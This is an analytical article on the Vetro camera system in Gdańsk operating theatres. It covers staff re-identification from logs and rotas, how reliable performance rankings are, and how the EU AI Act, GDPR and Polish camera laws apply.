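It is also harder to accommodate a patient's refusal with a permanent system than in a study. When one patient withdrew consent in the gynaecological checklist study, the researchers left out that operation. If a patient in Gdańsk objected to Vetro, staff might have to switch it off or use another theatre, and the log would have a gap.

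Among the French patients, 70 per cent of those who had suffered complications wanted to be able to use the recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47 per cent of the others. Most staff feared that recordings would be used this way. But recordings can also help the surgeon. Nguyen, Holderread and colleagues describe a Louisiana lawsuit over a bile duct injury in which video helped show that the surgeon had met the standard of care, and the court dismissed the case.

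The symptoms in that case appeared on the eleventh day after surgery. Under Houston's current rules, the sound would already have been deleted, but the video would have been kept for almost three more weeks. Lawsuits rarely start within a month, so someone would have had to save the video before it was deleted too. A short retention period reduces the risk of leaks and of managers browsing old footage, but it also removes evidence that might clear a surgeon or support an injured patient.

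### Deleting the video on Danish wards

Teton, the Danish company, goes further than Houston by deleting its video after turning it into 3D representations. Nobody can then leak a patient's picture or replay a nurse's mistake in court. This matters particularly on the wards where Teton's system is used, because patients there are awake and the camera may film them for days, including while they wash or dress.

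Dina reports Teton's claim that its system cuts night-shift workload by 25 per cent. No published study supporting the figure has turned up. It is also unclear what Teton means by workload. If a nurse spent three hours of a ten-hour night checking on patients, a 25 per cent cut in total work would require the system to save two and a half of those hours. A 25 per cent cut in the number of checks would save only 45 minutes.

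Deleting video does not delete the data the software has extracted from it. If those data show that someone entered room 12 at 3:10 and left at 3:14, a manager who knows who was on duty can often work out who it was. The same is true of a theatre log, even one with no pictures or names.

### How a rota puts names to the times

VitVio says that Vetro does not track individual people. Even if that is true of the software, UCK could still get a record of each person's speed by matching a theatre's log with the hospital's rota. For example, the log might give only the type of surgery and the length of each turnover, but the rota would show who was working at the time.

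| Day | Type of surgery | Turnovers in the log | Nurse on the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ear, nose and throat | 38 and 42 minutes | Anna |
| Tuesday | Spine | 51 and 53 minutes | Beata |
| Wednesday | Spine | 48 and 52 minutes | Anna |
| Thursday | Spine | 50 and 54 minutes | Beata |
| Friday | Ear, nose and throat | 39 and 41 minutes | Anna |

Anna's average is 43 minutes and Beata's is 52. These averages take a minute to calculate in a spreadsheet, and no camera has to recognise Anna or Beata. Surgeons are even easier to compare, because the operating list names the surgeon for every case and the log gives the times of incision and closure.

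Most of the nine-minute difference arises because Beata worked only on spinal operations, which need more instruments. In spinal surgery alone, Anna averages 50 minutes and Beata 52. If turnovers of the same type typically vary by ten minutes in either direction (one standard deviation), each nurse would need about 190 of them before a two-minute difference exceeded the usual margin of error. Even if each nurse did only spinal surgery, with two turnovers a day, that would take about 95 working days, or more than four months.

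When several people work on each case, software can still estimate each person's share:

time = usual time for this type of case + surgeon's difference + nurse's difference + chance

It chooses the differences that best fit all the cases together. This works only if people change teams often enough. If Anna always worked with the same surgeon, nobody could tell from the times which of them was slow.

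Hospitals could track some of their staff's work before they had cameras. *Operative Team Familiarity and Specialization at an Academic Medical Center* (2023) linked 37,364 operations to 150 surgeons and 222 nurses to measure how often the same people worked together. Cameras also time stages that nobody timed before, and they remove the leeway in handwritten records. Tony DeDominico, a vice president at Houston Methodist, said that staff who entered the theatre at 7:36 instead of 7:30 would sometimes record 7:30. Correcting this improves the data, but it also means that a six-minute delay can be traced to a particular person.

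A camera system that does not identify people can still be used to monitor them. To prevent this, UCK would have to keep the log separate from the rota and the operating list, or release only averages that cover many people. Keeping the log separate would also stop UCK from using it to plan each surgeon's operations.

### What the Houston knee study measured

Loo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with real staff in their study of knee replacements. Staff differed significantly in every phase except the patient's exit, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in cases, workload and teams. The largest differences were among surgeons during the operation, followed by those among circulating nurses (who fetch supplies and keep records) and scrub nurses (who handle the sterile instruments) during room set-up.

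Statistical significance shows that some staff differ, but not that each person's score is reliable. The study's F values help here (these are unrelated to the F1 score). F compares the variation between people's averages with the variation that chance alone would produce, so a value near 1 means that there is little besides chance. If everyone did a similar number of cases, the share of the variation that reflects real differences is roughly:

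real share = 1 − 1/F

| Group and phase | Spread across the middle half | F | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, operation | 29.7 minutes | 28.4 | 96% |
| Circulating nurses, set-up | 9.6 minutes | 1.3 | 23% |
| Scrub nurses, set-up | 6.9 minutes | 1.4 | 29% |

The last column is my rough calculation from the F values that Loo and colleagues published, not a result they report. It suggests that the differences between surgeons are real, although surgeons may not control all the reasons for them. The nurses' scores are mostly noise. With a real share of 23 per cent, the true spread among circulating nurses would be a bit under five minutes instead of almost ten, so a ranking would mostly reflect chance.

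The surgeons' figures have good uses. If a surgeon takes 20 minutes longer than average for a knee replacement, three booked in a row at the average length will end an hour late, and the whole team will stay late. Booking the surgeon's usual time is fairer to everyone, including the last patient. Comparing surgeons can also help people learn, for example if a fast surgeon's team lays out its instruments in a way that others could copy. And precise times can clear someone of blame for a delay caused by a late porter.

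Speed is a poor measure of quality, though. The adjustments may not account for a patient's unusual anatomy or a surgeon's reputation for taking difficult cases. UCK trains doctors, and a surgeon who lets trainees do part of the operation will probably look slow. Loo and colleagues' summary does not link the times to infections, repeat operations or how well patients could walk afterwards.

People may also hurry if they know someone is comparing their times. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports such complaints from nurses who advise patients by phone for Kaiser Permanente, an American health group. In KVIA's reprint, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses say managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. Theatre work differs from phone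 advice, but the temptation to hurry is similar. Counting the instruments again adds a minute to the logged time, and the log doesn't show the harm this may prevent.

UCK could get most of the benefit without ranking nurses. It could use surgeons' usual times to improve bookings, and compare types of surgery to see where set-up takes longest. The knee study gives little reason to rank nurses as well, because the scores are too weak a measure of the individual nurse to justify the pressure.

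## The European and Polish rules that apply in Gdańsk

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two Polish laws on cameras already apply to Vetro. The Polish laws may be the hardest for UCK to satisfy, because neither clearly permits filming an operating theatre to make it more efficient. The main duties of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, don't apply yet, although the Act has received most of the legal attention in coverage of Vetro.

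### Whether Vetro monitors workers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, and point 4 concerns employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, and point 4(b) covers AI intended to be used to make decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers.

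The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extend this wording to self-employed people whose situation resembles that of employees, which would probably include many doctors who work for Polish hospitals on contract. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm still expects national authorities to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the final version is due by the end of 2026. It had apparently not appeared by early December.

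Read literally, the "and" in "monitor and evaluate" excludes software that only records what happens. The Commission reads it as "or", so systematic monitoring would be enough for the rules to apply, even if it had no effect on anyone's pay or hours. A court could reject this reading as stricter than the law's wording. But if the "and" in "performance and behaviour", in the same sentence, were also read literally, software that rated workers only on their speed would escape the rules, which can hardly be what the legislators wanted.

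VitVio now says Vetro logs stages and flags delays without tracking individuals. The best argument that this isn't worker monitoring comes from an example on the European Commission's AI Act website, in which a courier company's software follows parcels, detects when one strays from its route and informs only the employee in charge. The software isn't high-risk because any monitoring of people is incidental. Vetro similarly follows an operation through a series of steps and sends a warning when it is late.

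The comparison is weaker on who receives the information. The draft guidelines exempt a tool that supports workers only if its warnings go to the worker and nobody else in the organisation. A warning that helps a manager move the last patient to another theatre does not meet that condition. A turnover also depends on a handful of people in one room, so its length reveals more about them than a late parcel reveals about any one courier. The guidelines count speed of work as performance, but their example, deliveries per hour, concerns individual workers, so it is unclear whether timing a team counts as monitoring its members.

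The version of the software that VitVio described in January 2025 is much easier to classify. It checked adherence to safety protocols and produced reports for debriefings. The draft guidelines list adherence to workplace rules as a type of behaviour, so this version would probably be high-risk. VitVio's main defence would be that the guidelines exclude systems used "purely and exclusively" for medical and safety reasons. The guidelines don't make clear whether this covers patients' safety or only workers' safety. Even if it covers patients, the Birmingham pilot was also meant to improve efficiency, so safety was not its only purpose.

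Vetro also helps coordinate staff, which could bring it under the rules. Software that sends the nearest available cleaner to a theatre would generally fall outside them, because availability and location are neutral criteria. If it learned which cleaner worked fastest and kept sending that person, it would be allocating tasks by individual behaviour. Kraszewski's assurance that Vetro supports staff instead of replacing them does not change this, because a system's purpose determines whether it is on the list, regardless of how much humans are involved.

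### How VitVio's description affects the classification

The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional materials and statements. VitVio is the provider because it develops Vetro and supplies it under its own name. UCK, which uses Vetro, is the deployer.

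VitVio's move away from describing "who is doing what" therefore has legal consequences. A company may narrow its product's purpose, and doing so is better than selling staff monitoring without safeguards. But the older descriptions are also promotional statements, and a regulator could ask whether they still apply. Clear instructions forbidding hospitals from using Vetro to assess individuals would be stronger evidence of the narrower purpose than a press statement.

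UCK could also make Vetro high-risk by changing what the system is used for. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that does this takes on the provider's duties. If UCK configured Vetro to rank nurses, for example, the hospital would have to document and test software it had not built.

The AI Act would be harder to apply if a manager matched the log with the rota in a spreadsheet, as in the comparison of Anna and Beata. One could argue that UCK had turned Vetro into a tool for evaluating staff. But an average in a spreadsheet isn't AI, so one could also argue that UCK had only used Vetro's output without changing its purpose. On the second view, the AI Act would not stop the comparison, and staff would have to rely on data protection and labour law.

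### The exemptions and profiling

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The exemptions cover AI that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a human has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
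- prepares for an assessment that comes later

The stage log could well count as a narrow procedural task. The Act gives the example of software that turns unstructured data into structured data, and Vetro turns video into a list of times. Under the draft guidelines, however, software that scores or ranks its input does more than a procedural task, and an agent that decides which delay deserves a manager's attention may do so too. VitVio couldn't avoid this by splitting Vetro into separate modules, because the guidelines treat connected AI agents that serve a common high-risk purpose as one system.

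The other exemptions fit less well. Vetro records times itself instead of refining the nurse's entries, and it doesn't review past decisions. A log that planners consult months later might count as preparation, but a specific recommendation about a case in progress would not.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. If it decides that one does, it must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. Recent changes to the Act kept both duties but reduced the information a provider has to register, and authorities may ask to see the reasons (Lewis Silkin, 2026). UCK's staff could learn from a registration that VitVio regarded Vetro as falling under Annex III but exempt. VitVio doesn't have to register Vetro if it thinks Annex III doesn't cover it.

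A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The rule exists because even a simple sorting program can harm people if it sorts them by judgements about their character or ability. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) considers the rule particularly relevant to monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring.

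An anonymous list of stages isn't profiling, but a forecast based on a surgeon's usual speed might be. Suppose Vetro's records show that one surgeon usually takes 140 minutes for a knee replacement and another 100, and Vetro uses this to predict when each operation will end. On a strict reading, this is profiling, because it predicts an aspect of a named person's work. VitVio could reply that Vetro is evaluating the schedule and not the surgeon. An example in the draft guidelines supports that reply. Customs software that uses data about companies to assess the risk of a shipment isn't profiling, because it assesses the goods. But a surgeon's usual speed is much closer to a judgement about a person, so VitVio would be unwise to rely on the example. Vetro may lose its exemption if it is used to book each surgeon's usual time, which is one of the best uses of a theatre log.

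### When the duties would reach UCK

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, about two months before installation began in Gdańsk. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules because of delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed a flexible start tied to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

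The rules could start to apply to an already installed system much later than December 2027, the date used in Dina's article. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the EU market before the rules for it applied comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawfully supplied unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The systems in the first Gdańsk theatres could therefore exempt those installed later in the rest of UCK's operating block, and even in other EU hospitals, as long as the design stays the same.

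The protection also extends to the hospital, because Article 111(2) refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers. So UCK would not have to follow the Act's rules on human oversight or on informing workers, although other laws impose similar duties.

A recital in the original Act equates a significant change in design with a "substantial modification", which includes a change of intended purpose. Retraining Vetro to recognise draping more accurately probably wouldn't count, but adding operative notes might. Notes added before December 2027 become part of the protected design. Adding them later could bring the whole system under the Act, which gives VitVio a legal reason to rush the functions that need the most testing.

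Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by a separate deadline, 2 August 2030, even if a system's design never changes. The regulation limits this deadline to high-risk systems, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes it as applying to any type of AI system.

The Act doesn't define "public authority", so it is arguable whether UCK is one. UCK is a public hospital attached to a state university and earns most of its revenue from the public insurer. The later deadline is meant to stop old systems from staying in public use indefinitely, which is a reason to include such hospitals. But running an operating theatre involves no official powers. Article 27 of the Act also refers to "bodies governed by public law", which would clearly include UCK, so "public authorities" may mean something narrower. VitVio could also deny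 that it intended Vetro for public authorities, since it sells the system to private hospitals too.

| Situation | When the high-risk duties would apply at UCK |
|---|---|
| Vetro isn't high-risk | Never |
| High-risk because of worker monitoring, with a significant design change after 2 December 2027 | From the change |
| High-risk, no such change, and UCK counts as a public authority | By 2 August 2030 |
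| High-risk, no such change, and UCK doesn't count as a public authority | No fixed date |

Staff therefore cannot count on the AI Act to protect them from December 2027, even if a regulator decides that Vetro monitors them.

### What the duties would involve

Most of the work would fall to VitVio, but UCK would have substantial duties of its own.

| VitVio, as provider | UCK, as deployer |
|---|---|
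| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Document the design and the training data | Check that any input data it controls is suitable |
| Make human oversight possible | Appoint trained people to oversee the system |
| Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Test the system and declare its accuracy | Watch for faults and report them to VitVio |
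| Assess compliance, apply the CE mark and register the system | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, because the company is in London | Inform workers and their representatives before use |

The accuracy duty would require VitVio to give UCK accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which would fill one of the largest gaps in what is known about Vetro. No outside body would need to check the figures first, since providers of employment systems assess their own compliance. The duty to inform workers would prevent a surprise like the one that nurses described in Boston, though it doesn't give workers a veto.

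*Poland Trends and Developments* (Kiełtyka, Gładkowski and Kiełtyka, 2025) explains the duty on input data using the example of a hospital that analyses X-rays with AI. The hospital is responsible for the quality of the images it feeds into the system. For Vetro, the equivalent would be keeping the cameras clean and unobstructed and the planned schedule correct.

Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure. For a startup such as VitVio, this would probably be the 3 per cent, so losing access to the market would be a greater threat than the fine.

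A few parts of the Act already apply. VitVio and UCK must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus relaxed this duty and they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. VitVio has not announced such a function, but the ban would limit adding the stress measurements that some operating-theatre recorders collect.

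### Whether Vetro is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in individual patients. Software doesn't qualify just because a hospital uses it. EU guidance excludes scheduling and other administrative software, so a system that logs the stages of an operation and warns of delays is probably not a medical device.

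It is less clear whether the planned functions would make the software a medical device. Keeping an inventory of instruments is administrative, but warning the surgeon of a missing clamp before the wound is closed protects a particular patient. That could be seen as a medical purpose or just a more reliable count. An operative note that only records what the surgeon dictates is documentation. If Vetro estimated the patient's blood loss from the video and doctors used that figure to choose a treatment, the case for calling it a device would be strong.

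If Vetro became a medical device, its risk class would determine whether it needed outside approval. Manufacturers can certify most products in the lowest class themselves. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in a higher class and needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk only if the device needs outside assessment.

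The AI Act's additional duties would then start on 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so VitVio would need approval before supplying the function to any hospital in the EU. The 2028 date would not postpone the employment rules. A system that both wrote clinical notes and monitored workers could be high-risk on two grounds, with different starting dates.

If VitVio's system is a medical device, it could also lose the protection for systems already on the market, because the Omnibus requires the first unit to have been "lawfully" supplied. If a regulator found that VitVio had supplied that unit without the necessary medical device approval, the company would have trouble arguing that it protected all the later ones.

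AI that is a safety component of a regulated product can also be high-risk, but the Omnibus excludes functions that only improve performance or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger someone. That makes VitVio's system less likely to be high-risk on this ground, because a late delay alert seems unlikely to injure a patient.

No published coverage of the Gdańsk deployment mentions a CE mark or any other certification for Vetro. The first three functions probably don't need a medical device certificate. UCK should ask VitVio for its written reasons before accepting operative notes.

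### What the GDPR already requires

The GDPR treats a video of an operation as health data if anyone can work out who the patient is. Blurring the patient's face doesn't prevent identification, because UCK's schedule shows whose operation took place in that theatre at that time. The stage log is health data for the same reason, and it is also personal data about the staff as long as UCK can match it with the rota.

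The GDPR forbids using health data unless an exception applies. The most suitable exception covers medical care and the management of health services, so running a hospital well is an accepted reason. But the exception needs a basis in EU or national law, so the Polish rules on cameras matter here too. Consent is a poor alternative for the staff, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. If UCK relies on its public tasks instead, patients and staff have a right to object, and it must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

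UCK must also collect no more data than it needs. This makes ordinary video harder to justify, because the study of keyhole operations suggested that depth cameras may be enough for a stage log. VitVio would need to show that ordinary video does something UCK needs that depth cameras can't do. Instrument tracking might justify ordinary video later, but it is a weak argument for using it for the first three functions.

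UCK must carry out a data protection impact assessment before filming starts if the filming is likely to pose a high risk to people. In 2019, Poland's data protection office (UODO) published a list of activities that require an assessment, including monitoring employees' working time. UCK almost certainly needs one because the project combines health data, new technology and observation of workers. If UCK finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult UODO before filming starts. UCK has not published an assessment, but the GDPR doesn't require it to.

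If VitVio handles the data only on UCK's behalf, it is a processor. The two need a contract that limits VitVio to the hospital's instructions, controls its use of subcontractors and requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends. If VitVio also used the video to train its models for other customers, it would be pursuing its own purpose and need its own legal basis. VitVio has not said whether it does this. Sending data to London is a smaller problem, because the EU recognises British data protection as adequate.

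Polish law caps GDPR fines for public bodies such as UCK at PLN 100,000, far below the limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover that applies to companies. UODO can also order an organisation to stop using data, which would leave UCK unable to use the system it had installed.

### Polish law on cameras

An operating theatre is both a workplace and a treatment room, so two Polish laws apply to cameras there.

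| | Labour Code, Article 22² | Act on Medical Activity, Article 23a |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Employees | Mainly patients |
| Permitted purposes | Employees' safety, protection of property, control of production, protection of secrets | In treatment rooms, the patient's treatment or safety |
| Where the hospital sets the rules | Collective agreement or work regulations | Organisational regulations |
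| Longest storage of recordings | Three months, or longer if needed as evidence | Three months, unless another law provides otherwise |

Neither list mentions efficiency. The closest purpose in Article 22² is "control of production". That phrase could be read to cover any organised work process, including the flow of patients through a theatre block, but its ordinary meaning is closer to the manufacture of goods alone. Another reason for caution is that UODO's 2018 guide for employers advises against using cameras to supervise the quality of employees' work.

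Article 22³ of the Labour Code lets employers monitor work email where this is necessary to make full use of working time, and it extends the same permission to "other forms of monitoring". The more convincing reading is that this phrase excludes cameras, because Article 22² already lists the purposes for which employers may use them, and that list would achieve very little if employers could avoid it by calling cameras another form of monitoring. On the opposing reading, Article 22³ permits theatre cameras that are necessary to make full use of working time, which is close to what VitVio promises UCK.

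Both camera laws concern equipment that can record images, so VitVio couldn't avoid them just by deleting the pictures quickly or turning them into a 3D model. It would have a better argument that they don't apply if its system measured only movement or distance. Article 22³ might still cover such a system, and the GDPR would still apply if UCK could link the measurements to people.

The Act on Medical Activity is at least as restrictive. Since 2023, it has allowed hospitals to use cameras in rooms where they treat patients if the treatment or the patients' safety requires it. UCK could argue that keeping operations on schedule improves treatment, since delays prolong fasting and lead to cancellations. But the cameras must be necessary, and hospitals have long managed without them. An alert that prevented a specific danger to a patient during surgery would be much easier to justify than a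 log that helped to plan next month's schedule.

This leaves VitVio and UCK with an awkward choice. Describing Vetro as a safety tool would bring it closer to the purposes that the Polish camera laws allow. But if it protected patients by checking whether staff followed protocols, it would also move closer to the AI Act's category of worker monitoring. Describing it as an efficiency tool would move it further from both. A system used only for patient safety might satisfy both sets of rules, but UCK has announced one for logging, delays and preparation.

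The Labour Code also requires an employer to tell employees about cameras at least two weeks before switching them on, put up visible signs at least a day before, and give new employees the information in writing before they start work. UCK has not said publicly when or how it informed its theatre staff. Doctors on contracts aren't employees under the Labour Code, but the GDPR entitles them, like patients, to know who is filming them, why, and how long the hospital keeps the data.

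The three-month limit applies to the recordings, not to the times Vetro extracts from them. It therefore doesn't conflict with the AI Act's rule on keeping a system's logs for at least six months. UCK may keep the times as long as it needs them for its stated purpose. A planner might reasonably want several years of data on rare operations, but would seldom need staff names.

### Who could settle the questions

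In July 2026, Poland adopted a law to enforce the AI Act. The Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) creates a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, which supervises AI systems on the Polish market. Its voting members are a chair, two deputies and one person from, or chosen by, each of the authorities for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications. The data protection office (UODO) and the medical devices office have no vote, but the commission must cooperate with both.

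VitVio or UCK could ask this commission for an individual opinion on whether Vetro is high-risk. An application costs PLN 150 and must describe the facts fully and include the applicant's own legal view. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having agreed with the applicant's view. The opinion binds the commission, and an applicant can't suffer for following it, even if the commission later changes its mind. The commission may do that if, for example, the final EU guidelines differ from its opinion.

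Such an opinion would be cheap and quick, and the commission would publish an anonymised version that other hospitals could use. But it would be only as reliable as the application's description of Vetro. If a hospital described Vetro as a log of stages, the opinion would not protect it when Vetro was used to check how staff followed protocols.

An opinion that Vetro isn't high-risk would not make the cameras lawful under the Labour Code or the Act on Medical Activity. The AI Act explicitly lets member states keep rules that protect workers better. UODO would be the more important authority on the cameras themselves, and UCK could ask for its view without waiting for a complaint. No regulator is known to have ruled on Vetro.
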